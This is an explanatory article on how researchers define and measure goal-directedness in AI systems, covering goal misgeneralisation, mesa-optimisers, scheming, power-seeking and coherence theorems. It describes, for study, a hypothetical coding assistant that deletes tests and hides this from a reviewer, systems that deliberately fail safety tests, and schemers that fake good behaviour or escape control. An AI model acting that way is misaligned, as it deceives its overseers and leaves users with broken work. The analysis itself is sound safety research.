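# Measuring goal-directedness in AI systems, and why it matters for safety

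## What it means for an AI system to be goal-directed

Goal-directedness is how well a system's behaviour can be explained as the pursuit of some outcome. People readily attribute goals to one another, and psychologists have spent more than half a century working out when to attribute them to animals. AI safety researchers took up the question because many of their concerns involve a system competently pursuing an outcome nobody intended. Whether these concerns apply to a given system depends partly on whether its behaviour is directed at any outcome at all.

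Several research groups have tried to find ways to measure goal-directedness. They disagree about what a goal is, but they use a few of the same terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

### A mouse in a grid

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) starts with a mouse at the centre of a small grid. A piece of cheese is to its left or right, with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then moves. If it always moves towards the cheese, most people would say it is trying to get the cheese. A mouse that always goes left also gets the cheese in half the trials, but the evidence that it has a goal is much weaker.

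On a larger grid with walls, the mouse has to string moves together. Researchers usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, set one up for a language model that navigates a grid, and its parts carry over to the mouse:

- A *state* is a situation the mouse can be in, here the square it occupies (and the position of the cheese, if that varies).
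- An *action* is a move: up, down, left or right.
- A *transition function* gives the next state for each state and action. A move into an open square succeeds; a move into a wall leaves the mouse where it was.
- A *reward function* gives a number to each step, for instance 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise.
- A *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

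"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the mouse got there. The mouse's *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which it chooses an action in each state. Its expected return adds up the rewards that the policy collects on average, with the discount applied:

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

An *optimal* policy has the highest expected return. Suppose the cheese is three moves away and γ is 0.9. The direct route has a return of 0.9², or 0.81, because the first move isn't discounted. A route with a two-step detour has a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls this shortfall of 0.15 *regret*, and counts a policy as approximately optimal if its return is within a chosen threshold of the best. Training seldom finds the exact optimum,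 so in practice evaluators mostly encounter near-optimal policies. These can differ considerably from one another, since even a mouse that ignores the cheese in one maze out of a thousand has close to the highest average return.

A reward function is part of the environment or the training procedure. An experimenter writes it, and the training algorithm adjusts the mouse so that it collects more reward, but the mouse need not have adopted that reward as a goal. A *utility function* also scores outcomes, but an evaluator uses it as a hypothesis about what the mouse is trying to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues try a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time has an expected utility of 0.6, compared with 0 for a mouse that moves at random and 1 for one that always gets it.

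Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that very different utility functions can express the same preference. Scores of 10 and 0 would describe the cheese-seeking mouse just as well as +1 and −1. The paper also treats reward functions as a limited language for goals. Reward functions that depend only on the most recent step cannot express some ways of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable, so an evaluator who searches only among these functions could miss a goal.

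### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an influential account of when the mouse actually has the goal of getting the cheese, and it does not require examining the inside of the mouse. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, one works from its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, one assumes that it will do what it is designed to do, which is how anyone predicts when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what drives it. From the *intentional stance*, one treats it as a rational agent, works out which beliefs it ought to have given its place in the world and which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires.

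We can predict what a mouse will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it. A hungry mouse that smells cheese on the left believes the cheese is there and wants it, so it will go left. If a wall is in the way, the same strategy predicts a detour, with no knowledge of the mouse's nervous system. The predictions need not be exact to be useful. Dennett noted that in a typical chess position, assuming that a player wants to win narrows many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen plausible ones. On his view, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably.

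An obvious objection is that the standard is too easy to meet. Dennett raised it himself, using a lectern as his example. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This predicts that it will stay put, and it does. But everyone already knew that and chose the beliefs and desires to fit, so attributing them adds no predictive power. The same problem arises mathematically, because for any behaviour one can write a utility function that assigns 1 to the history that occurred and 0 to every other. A mouse that walks in circles then counts as a perfect maximiser. A useful measure has to exclude goals fitted after the fact, for instance by requiring the goal to be simpler than a list of what the mouse did.

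A harder objection, which Dennett credits to Robert Nozick, involves Martians so good at physics that they can predict human behavior particle by particle. They could do this without attributing beliefs and desires to humans, so perhaps goals exist only for observers with limited minds. Dennett replied that such Martians would miss a real pattern. Countless different finger movements can place the same order for shares, with the same effect on the market, and only a description of what the broker wants groups them together. Adopting the intentional stance is optional, but how well it predicts behavior is a matter of fact. MacDermott and colleagues measure this with maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which compares the predictions of a utility function with random guessing.

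### Goals as something inside the system

On the structural account, a system has a goal if it contains a representation of an outcome and that representation drives its choice of actions. Abel and Ho describe goals this way, as representations that control behaviour and combine with one another and with knowledge of the world. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch. A habit can look the same from outside, but it doesn't combine with new knowledge in this way.

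Psychologists distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit by *devaluation*, which means making a previously rewarding outcome unrewarding. In one version, the experimenter moves the water in a maze. If a rat with little training stops running to the old location, researchers take this as evidence that it represented the goal, whereas a rat that keeps running there is acting from habit. Researchers observe only the rat's behaviour and use it to infer what the rat represents internally.

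Researchers can look for goals directly inside an artificial network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found 11 channels, or groups of internal units, that track where the cheese is, and they could steer which goal the network pursued by changing a single activation. The intervention matters more than the tracking, because a network might register the cheese's location without using it. They also concluded that this small network had several goals, which depended on context, so the structural account does not guarantee that a network has a single goal stored in one place. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also recommends intervening to distinguish the mere appearance of goals from a mechanism that holds goal information and keeps it stable.

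The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same mouse. A mouse might have memorised a move for every square of a single maze. The cheese hypothesis would predict its moves perfectly until somebody moved the cheese, even though nothing inside the mouse represents cheese. The opposite case worries safety researchers more. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with a misaligned internal goal could behave well, or fail a safety test, whenever that serves the goal. An evaluator who only watched its behaviour would attribute the wrong goal to it. Dennett also treated a pattern in behaviour and a matching pattern in the brain as separate empirical claims. He noted that evidence for the first does not establish the second.

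In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they find problems in both approaches. One of their examples takes the cheese out of the grid. An agent can still have the goal of reaching the cheese when there is none to reach, but its search would look exactly like aimless wandering because every route is now as good as any other.

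### Capability, coherence and agency

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and abilities towards a given goal. This differs from *capability*, which is what a system can do when it makes full use of its abilities. For example, a mouse with a blocked nose that finds the cheese on 60% of trials is fully goal-directed if no mouse with that nose could do better, whereas a keen-nosed mouse with the same score is not, because it could find the cheese more often. Most of the language models tested also failed to make full use of their abilities. They could estimate the height of a toy block reasonably well when that was their only task, but did much worse when the estimate was one step in building a tower.

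*Coherence* is the degree to which a system's choices fit together as service to the same ends. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, give it an exact form. Each object gets a score, and the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

If cheese scores 2, a nut 1 and a leaf 0, the mouse should pick cheese over the nut 73% of the time, the nut over the leaf 73%, and cheese over the leaf 88%. If a mouse preferred cheese to the nut and the nut to the leaf, but the leaf to cheese, no set of scores could describe its choices.

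Brown and Young trained 108 maze agents to reach either one coloured shape or two in successive stages, then offered them 276 pairs of objects, most of which the agents had never met in training. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the favourite in about 90% of the others, although nothing in the training required a consistent order of preference. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, so the agents were not simply pursuing the last object they had learned to reach. Coherent choices therefore don't guarantee that a system pursues the goal its training was meant to teach. Coherence in this sense is also not enough for having a goal, because an agent that picks at random from every pair fits the scoring model perfectly, with equal scores for all objects.

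*Agency* is the broadest of these ideas. MacDermott and colleagues cite the standard philosophical theory, which defines it as the capacity for intentional action, meaning action that can be explained by mental states such as goals. Other definitions also require that the system distinguish itself from its surroundings and initiate actions that affect them. AI companies use "agent" more loosely, for a language model that can use tools and take many steps without human intervention. Goal-directedness is one part of agency, but calling a product an agent does not show how goal-directed it is.

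### Assigned and unintended goals

None of this settles which goal a system pursues. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they later put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. It could still navigate well, but it went to a place the experimenters had not meant it to seek. In the training mazes, going to the corner and going to the cheese had required the same moves, so the reward could not distinguish between the two goals.

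A test for cheese-seeking alone would give this mouse a low score, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that it had no goal. An evaluator could just as easily see a rival goal where there is none, because a system can depart from its assigned task for other reasons. Arghal and colleagues told their language model to reach a target square in a grid that also held a key, which opened nothing. The model still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards it. These results could mean that the model valued the key a little, or that keys usually matter in puzzles of this kind and it was slow to notice that this one did not.

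### What researchers expect, and where they disagree

Nearly all writers agree that a goal-directed system should *generalise*. If the situation changes, its behaviour should change in whatever way still serves the goal, at least where the system is competent enough to do so. Most writers also treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree.

The fields disagree about whether a goal-directed system must be *far-sighted*. Writers on AI risk generally expect it to weigh distant consequences, because the behaviours they fear, such as deceiving an overseer now in order to act freely later, benefit the system only over time. Psychologists and Dennett don't require this, so on their accounts a mouse that never looks beyond the next square can still want the cheese.

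The link between goal-directedness and *competence* is less clear. A poor chess player is trying to win just as much as a good one, so most accounts require only enough ability for the goal to be visible in the system's behaviour, and structural accounts can do without even that. Many researchers expect a more goal-directed system to move towards its goal more efficiently. But some proposed designs choose at random among the best few per cent of actions, in the hope of reaching a goal without the side effects of extreme optimisation, and it is unclear whether they should count as less goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues complain that much of the AI safety literature equates goal-directedness with success at reaching a goal, and so confuses it with capability.

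Philosophers and researchers disagree about what a system needs in order to have goals. Dennett attributed beliefs and desires even to a thermostat, though only in a very minimal sense. Researchers who require an internal search through possible plans would exclude the thermostat, and at least one of them also requires self-awareness. A single measure is unlikely to satisfy all of them.

### The evaluator's questions

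An evaluator who suspects an AI system of pursuing an unintended goal faces these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Does the danger in question require goal-directedness at all, and how much of it?
2. Can one assume that a capable system is goal-directed, or does one have to measure?
3. If there is a suspected goal, such as the cheese, how well does it predict what the system does?
4. If there is no suspect, does the behaviour still resemble that of a system that optimises for something?
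5. When the system falls short, was it unable to do better, or did it not use the ability it had?
6. Do its errors lean consistently towards some other outcome, or do they scatter from one attempt to the next?
7. Does the apparent goal persist in new situations, and does anything inside the system represent it and drive the behaviour?
8. What does a high or a low reading entitle a safety assessor to conclude?

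## Why pursuing an unintended goal requires goal-directedness

A large part of AI safety research is about one kind of failure, in which a system works competently towards an outcome nobody wanted. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) calls coherent, goal-directed behaviour a key prerequisite for this failure. Everitt and colleagues similarly write that an AI system will use unethical or unsafe means to reach a longer-term goal only if it is excessively goal-directed.

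Neither group spells out the argument, but it has three steps:

1. In the failures at issue, a system adjusts what it does to the situation so as to reach an outcome that neither its developers nor its users intended.
2. A system that adjusts what it does in this way is goal-directed.
3. So a system that is not goal-directed cannot fail in this way.

The conclusion follows as long as "goal-directed" means the same thing in steps 2 and 3. Step 1 limits the argument to certain failures. A medical model that misreads a blurred scan may cause a death, but it wasn't adjusting anything to bring about a wrong diagnosis, so the argument does not apply to it.

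In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) similarly reserves the word "misaligned" for unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. If a trading system loses money because it misjudged a share price, the loss is unintended but the behaviour is not misaligned, because the system was still trying to make money. Misaligned behaviour is typically competent, more like an employee stealing from the company than one giving a bad presentation. Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way of telling the two kinds of failure apart.

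### CoinRun

The standard demonstration of an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal comes from a simple video game called CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. The level ends when the character gets the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 time steps.

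Besides the experiment in which a cheese-seeking mouse ran to an empty corner, Langosco and colleagues did a similar one with CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agent could still get past enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

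The reward function was correct, since only the coin earned a reward. But as in the mouse's mazes, pursuing either goal earned that reward during training, because running to the right-hand end always led to the coin.

Langosco and colleagues call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its developers intended. This differs from the better-known problem of a badly written reward function, where a system earns a high reward by doing something its developers dislike. An agent with a misgeneralised goal does badly even by the reward it was trained on.

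An agent that runs to the right will pick up some coins by accident, so its success rate means little without a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 others with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a crude policy that switched at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. They think the agent's small lead may reflect only its skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and in one level they found it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their agent with a policy that can't see the coin. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than that policy, so the coin may still have influenced it slightly.

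Armstrong and colleagues also tested their company's proprietary method, which generated two candidate reward functions and let a human pick the right one. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels and turned back for it where the original agent had stayed at the wall. The result deserves some caution because the company was testing its own product, but it does show that the original agent was passing up coins it could have reached.

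"Go right" was only a guess at the agent's goal. The agent might instead have been seeking the end wall, because the coin had always stood beside it. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it reached it. However, the *critic*, the part of the trained system that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin, so an evaluator who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

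In CoinRun, the problem was easy to reduce. Placing the coin at a random location in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level. But both remedies require the developer to know which two goals to separate, and Langosco and colleagues expect rival goals to be common in complex environments.

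An unintended goal need not match the intended one perfectly. In another game, an agent collected keys and used them to open chests. It was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where keys were always worth having. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them.

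### Necessary but not sufficient

An agent that misses the coin might also have stopped functioning properly. To tell the difference, Langosco and colleagues ask whether a goal or a fixed routine better explains the path τ that the agent took:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible fixed policies d

Here η is the plausibility of each reward function or policy before anyone has seen the path. Under this definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent earns a low reward in a new situation and p_agent is higher on average than p_device.

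In a test on a small grid, one policy reached the goal square wherever it was, and another reliably went to the square where the goal used to be. The calculation gave each of them a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. For a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random everywhere else, the probability was only 0.07. The method is hard to apply outside small grids because it requires a sensible list of possible goals and the computation soon becomes intractable.

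A system can also do what its developers want without pursuing anything. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of a bottle cap. Its designer searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap does no searching of its own. They say much the same of neural networks that classify images: training optimises them to make few errors, but in general they do not optimise for anything themselves. This completes the table:

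| | Does what its developers intended | Does something else |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | A maze agent reaches the goal square wherever the experimenters put it | The CoinRun agent runs past the coin to the end of the level |
| Not goal-directed | An image classifier labels photographs correctly | A maze policy that memorised one route gets stuck when it starts from another square |

Only the CoinRun agent is pursuing an unintended goal. The agent following a memorised route also fails, but its behaviour isn't directed at a goal. Goal-directedness is therefore necessary for pursuing an unintended goal, but it isn't sufficient, because the successful maze agent is just as goal-directed as the CoinRun agent and its goal is the intended one. An evaluator can't distinguish these two agents by a high score on a measure of goal-directedness.

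Langosco and colleagues consider failures like the one in CoinRun potentially more dangerous than failures like the memorised route. An agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad situations, whereas an incapable agent can only cause accidents.

### Threat models that depend on goals

Hubinger and colleagues are concerned with optimisers that developers never meant to build. Training searches through possible neural networks for one that scores well. The network it finds might itself search through possible plans for ones that score well on its own objective. They call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*. Its objective only has to agree with the training objective on the training data. For example, an agent might be trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If its objective is to reach red things, it will ignore a blue door and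 go to a red object instead.

Human evolution is a loose analogy. Natural selection favored humans who passed on their genes, but people have their own goals, and some decide not to have children.

A network that does no such search has no objective of its own that could go wrong, so Hubinger and colleagues suggest that preventing mesa-optimisers might remove the need to align them. They assume that internal search leads to coherent objectives, but concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherent objectives. Langosco and colleagues add that goal misgeneralisation can occur without any mesa-optimiser. An evaluator who found no search inside a network therefore could not conclude that it had no unintended goals.

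*Scheming* is a more specific threat. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the word for an AI system's performing well in training in order to gain power later. Such a system has to understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the current *episode* (roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes it to optimise), and conclude that performing well now will give it, or other AI systems, more power afterwards. Carlsmith assumes throughout that the systems he discusses are goal-directed, though he warns that this assumption is "not innocuous". By goal-directed, he means that they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.

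It makes a difference to his best-known number. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25%, but only for a coherently goal-directed system that understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than a human. The overall probability for systems of that capability is lower:

P(scheming) = P(scheming | goal-directed and aware) × P(goal-directed and aware)

Someone who accepts the 25% but thinks training has only a 50% chance of producing such a system should put the overall probability at 0.25 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

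Carlsmith's earlier report covers power-seeking more broadly. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any objective, so a capable system that plans ahead and understands its situation may have a reason to acquire them. A system without an objective would not have this reason. The first of the report's six premises therefore includes planning in pursuit of objectives. From the six premises, Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% a year later. He leaves open whether one could reach a similar conclusion without mentioning goals, by asking how a system's training would generalise to new situations, but he finds the argument strongest when it assumes something like planning.

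### How much goal-directedness is required

The claim that only goal-directed systems can pursue unintended goals can be read in two ways. The weaker reading is that the system must have some goal in some situations. This is nearly true by definition, since a system that pursues an outcome is directed at that outcome while it pursues it.

Even the weak reading needs a lower limit, because if it counted goals attributed after the fact, such as a lectern's goal of staying put, everything would be goal-directed and the claim would be empty. Carlsmith's account of planning sets a modest but non-trivial requirement. It excludes thermostats, forest fires and robots that twitch at random, but it doesn't require objectives to be simple, long-term or constant across circumstances. It also allows for a system that has no objectives until somebody gives it a task.

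It is doubtful that the system must have a single stable goal that it pursues everywhere, as a strong reading would require, because a goal held briefly, or in only one role, can still do harm. Suppose a company asks a coding assistant to get a program through its tests by the evening, and the assistant deletes the tests and hides the change from the reviewer. The next day, on a different task, it does not try to pass tests. The assistant has no lasting goal, but the company is left with a broken program that appears to work.

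Carlsmith gives a more serious example in his report on scheming. A system that cares only about its reward in the current episode might still fake good behaviour, or even try to escape human control, to get that reward. This is more likely if the episode is long.

Carlsmith also doubts that advanced systems will have what he calls *clean* goal-directedness. In a clean system, the goal is separate from the general-purpose machinery for achieving goals, so changing the goal would redirect the machinery. In a *messy* one, habits, impulses and rules of thumb together produce behaviour that looks purposeful overall. He suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. People reach for a biscuit without having decided to, but they can also plan a trip they have never made. He points out that humans seek power despite this messiness.

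Some threats require more than minimal goal-directedness. A helpful assistant can earn much of its reward through good habits, but a schemer has to behave well because it calculates that doing so will serve its goals, and it has to be ready to stop when that changes. Carlsmith therefore sees a case that scheming requires a higher standard of goal-directedness, although he doesn't insist on it.

He illustrates this with AlphaStar, an AI system that plays the strategy game StarCraft. AlphaStar adapts its play well enough to win, which suggests some goal-directedness. But it would have to be far more goal-directed to be a schemer, which would play well as part of a plan to gain power after training. A schemer would, however, only need to keep the same goal until its plan succeeded.

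Too much goal-directedness may be a problem even when the goal is the intended one. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles depend on pursuing goals only partially. Making money is fine, for example, but not by fraud.

The two readings need different tests. On the weak reading, an evaluator should look for any situation or role in which the system's behaviour adapts to serve an outcome nobody intended. One clear case would show that the danger is real. Finding none is much weaker evidence that the danger is absent, because the system may behave differently in an untested role.

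The evaluator should test the whole product as well as the models inside it. Carlsmith imagines an automated chief executive made up of several AI systems. One generates business plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. The combined system tries to maximise the company's earnings even if none of its components does.

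On the strong reading, the evaluator should check whether the same goal predicts behaviour in many unrelated situations. This evidence is relevant to threats that take months to develop, such as scheming. But a low score doesn't show that a system is safe, because the coding assistant that deleted the tests would also score low.

### Harm without goals

Critics can fairly object that systems without goals also cause serious harm. Armstrong and colleagues mention a self-driving car that kills a jaywalking pedestrian. They attribute such failures to training that taught the wrong goal, but a simpler possible explanation is that the car failed to recognise a pedestrian in an unexpected place.

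In cases of misuse, a person supplies the goal. A language model can help a thief by explaining how to hotwire a car without having a goal of its own.

Harm can also come from many systems acting at once. Suppose thousands of trading programs each have a fixed rule to sell if the price drops by 5%. One such drop triggers sales, which push the price down further and trigger more sales. The price crashes, although nobody intended the crash and none of the programs was pursuing it.

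Carlsmith accepts that AI raises many other worries, including other routes to catastrophe, but he argues that harm from systems that do not seek power is easier to contain. Such a system can only do damage with the power it already has, and won't try to keep that power when people intervene. He compares this kind of harm to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. He therefore sees power-seeking as the most salient route from unintended AI behaviour to an existential catastrophe.

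This argument is more convincing for accidents than for misuse or harm caused by many systems together. A person misusing an AI system is an intelligent opponent who can hide, adapt and resist, even if the system has no goals. When many systems cause harm together, there may be no single system to switch off.

Carlsmith also acknowledges that pathogens and computer viruses, although they lack agency, are closer than nuclear waste to the danger he has in mind. Natural selection has optimised pathogens to spread, much as a designer optimises a bottle cap to hold water. Pathogens don't optimise for anything themselves, but they can still be extremely hard to stop.

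So a system that isn't goal-directed may still be dangerous. The argument shows only that if a system isn't goal-directed in the situations where people use it, then in those situations it will not scheme, seek power as a means to an end, or otherwise work around obstacles towards an outcome nobody intended. Precautions against a system that actively resists its overseers would then be unnecessary in those situations, but precautions against malfunction and misuse would still matter.

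Xu and Rivera conclude from this that developers would avoid these failures entirely if they could build a highly capable AI system that was not goal-directed. They speculate that dense feedback might help produce such a system, such as the feedback a language model receives when it learns to predict the next piece of a text. They allow that the system might not be able to compete with more agentic ones. They also discuss turning it into an agent later through reinforcement learning. Developers would then need to measure its goal-directedness again.

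## Whether goal-directedness can be assumed instead of measured

We would not need to measure goal-directedness if every capable AI system had to have it, or if none could. It is easy to show that some systems have it. Simple maze agents go to the target square wherever the experimenters put it, and the CoinRun agent kept heading for the right-hand end in levels it had never seen. Arguing that a particular kind of system, such as a language model that has only learned to predict text, pursues no goals would take evidence about that system.

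The idea that every sufficiently capable system must be goal-directed is harder to assess. Its best-known defence starts from mathematical results about rational choice.

### A money pump

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, imagines a customer who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose the customer will always pay one cent to swap a pizza for one they like better, and starts with mushroom:

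| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mushroom | Pineapple | 1 cent |
| 2 | Pineapple | Onion | 2 cents |
| 3 | Onion | Mushroom | 3 cents |

The customer has the original pizza back and is three cents poorer. Each trade gave the customer something they preferred to what they had, so the same trades could happen again.

Philosophers call this a *money pump*. As Gustafsson explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the victim has to know what choices are coming, because otherwise the loss might be due to ignorance and not to the victim's preferences. The customer would have had the same pizza and three more cents by refusing all three trades. Trading is therefore a *dominated* strategy, meaning that another strategy is better in at least one respect the customer cares about and worse in none.

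Any consistent ranking of the toppings would stop the pump. There are six without ties, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one over another. The loss doesn't have to be money. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, someone with circular preferences among three cities wastes a lot of time on taxi rides.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

A consistent ranking is enough for choices between certain outcomes, but most real choices are between *lotteries*, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied agents whose preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms:

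- *Completeness*: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Independence*: if X is better than Y, then a chance p of X, with Z otherwise, is better than the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
- *Continuity*: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

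They proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the possible outcomes, and p₁, p₂ and so on are their probabilities. The theorem puts no limit on what the agent values. The outcomes could be sums of money, pizzas or the number of times a robot twitches.

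Independence is the least obvious axiom, and people often violate it. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, these preferences require:

u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m)

0.5 × u($1m) < 0.45 × u($5m)

Doubling both sides of the second line gives u($1m) < 0.9 × u($5m), which contradicts the first. No utility function fits both preferences.

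Yudkowsky turns this into another money pump. A coin toss decides whether a person gets nothing or plays for a prize, and a switch sets the prize to either a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts at $1 million. Before the toss, the person prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, so they pay a penny to move the switch. If they win the toss, they now prefer the certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, so they pay a second penny to move the switch back.

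### From the theorem to capable machines

We cannot predict how an AI system will behave from the theorem alone, because the system might violate the axioms. Yudkowsky argues that violating them leads to dominated strategies, which a very capable system would not visibly follow. He accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But if a machine far more intelligent than us still made some mistakes of this kind, we probably could not spot them, so it would look to us as if it maximised expected utility. Yudkowsky presents this as a default expectation that allows for special cases, and says that his demonstrations are not proofs.

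Even if the argument works, it is only about behaviour. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a hospital administrator who saves as many lives as his budget allows. He might accept every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and reject every option above $600,000. He behaves as if he had put a consistent price on a life, but $510,000 and $590,000 both fit his choices, and he may never have thought of a price. Similarly, a system could behave like a utility maximiser without containing a representation of a goal.

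According to *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023), many writers on AI risk go further, typically arguing that a system that maximises expected utility will probably look goal-directed, acquire resources and resist being switched off.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah separates two reasons for expecting goal-directed AI. The first is that intelligence by itself implies goal-directedness, and the second is that people are particularly likely to build goal-directed systems. He disputes only the first, and supports his objection with a short proof.

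Take any policy π. Suppose that neither the policy nor the world involves chance, so that π always produces the same complete history, h_π, from the first step to the last. Now define a utility function over complete histories:

U(h) = 1 if h = h_π, and U(h) = 0 otherwise

No policy can score more than 1, and π scores exactly 1, so π maximises U. The proof works whatever π does.

For example, a robot that can either twitch or stay still at each of three steps has eight possible histories. If it always twitches, it perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to that history and 0 to the other seven. A robot that never moves also perfectly maximises a utility function, one that assigns 1 to the history in which it stays still at every step and 0 to the rest.

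When the world involves chance, the same policy can produce different histories, so Shah scores each step instead:

U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Over T steps, π scores T, which is the maximum. If π chooses at random, we can give a score of 1 to every action it might choose. Other policies may then score as high as π, but none can score higher.

The pizza customer's choices can be described as consistent in the same way. If the outcomes are complete histories, then keeping a mushroom pizza from the start and regaining it after three trades are different outcomes, and the customer might prefer the one with the trades. So we can't predict anything about a system's behaviour just from the fact that it maximises some utility function over complete histories.

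This matters for anyone designing a measure of goal-directedness. Suppose an evaluator tries many utility functions on a system and gives it the score of whichever fits best:

G(π) = the highest value of fit(π, U) among the candidate functions U

If the candidate utility functions include every function of complete histories, every system gets the maximum score. A useful measure must therefore either restrict the candidates, for instance to a suspected goal or to functions of the system's final state, or penalise complicated ones. A utility function that singles out one history of 1,000 two-way choices can take 1,000 bits to write down, as many as listing the choices.

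A preference for simple goals isn't always enough to rule out trivial ones. "Maximise twitching" is a very simple goal, but "always twitch" describes the robot just as simply, so attributing the goal adds nothing. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's proof but argues that the important question is whether utility maximisation is a good model of the system. MEG and reward sampling each include safeguards against trivial goals.

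### Utility over final outcomes

Defenders of coherence arguments reply that they never meant utility functions over just anything. *A simple toy coherence theorem* makes this reply precise by letting utility depend only on the final state of the world.

Suppose a robot can move between three rooms, A, B and C, at every step, but always stays in the room where it starts. When it starts in A, it could end up in B but doesn't, so if its behaviour is optimal, A must be worth at least as much to it as B. When it starts in B, the same reasoning shows that B is worth at least as much as A. A and B must therefore have equal value, and the same argument applies to C, so the only preference about the final room that explains the robot's behaviour is complete indifference.

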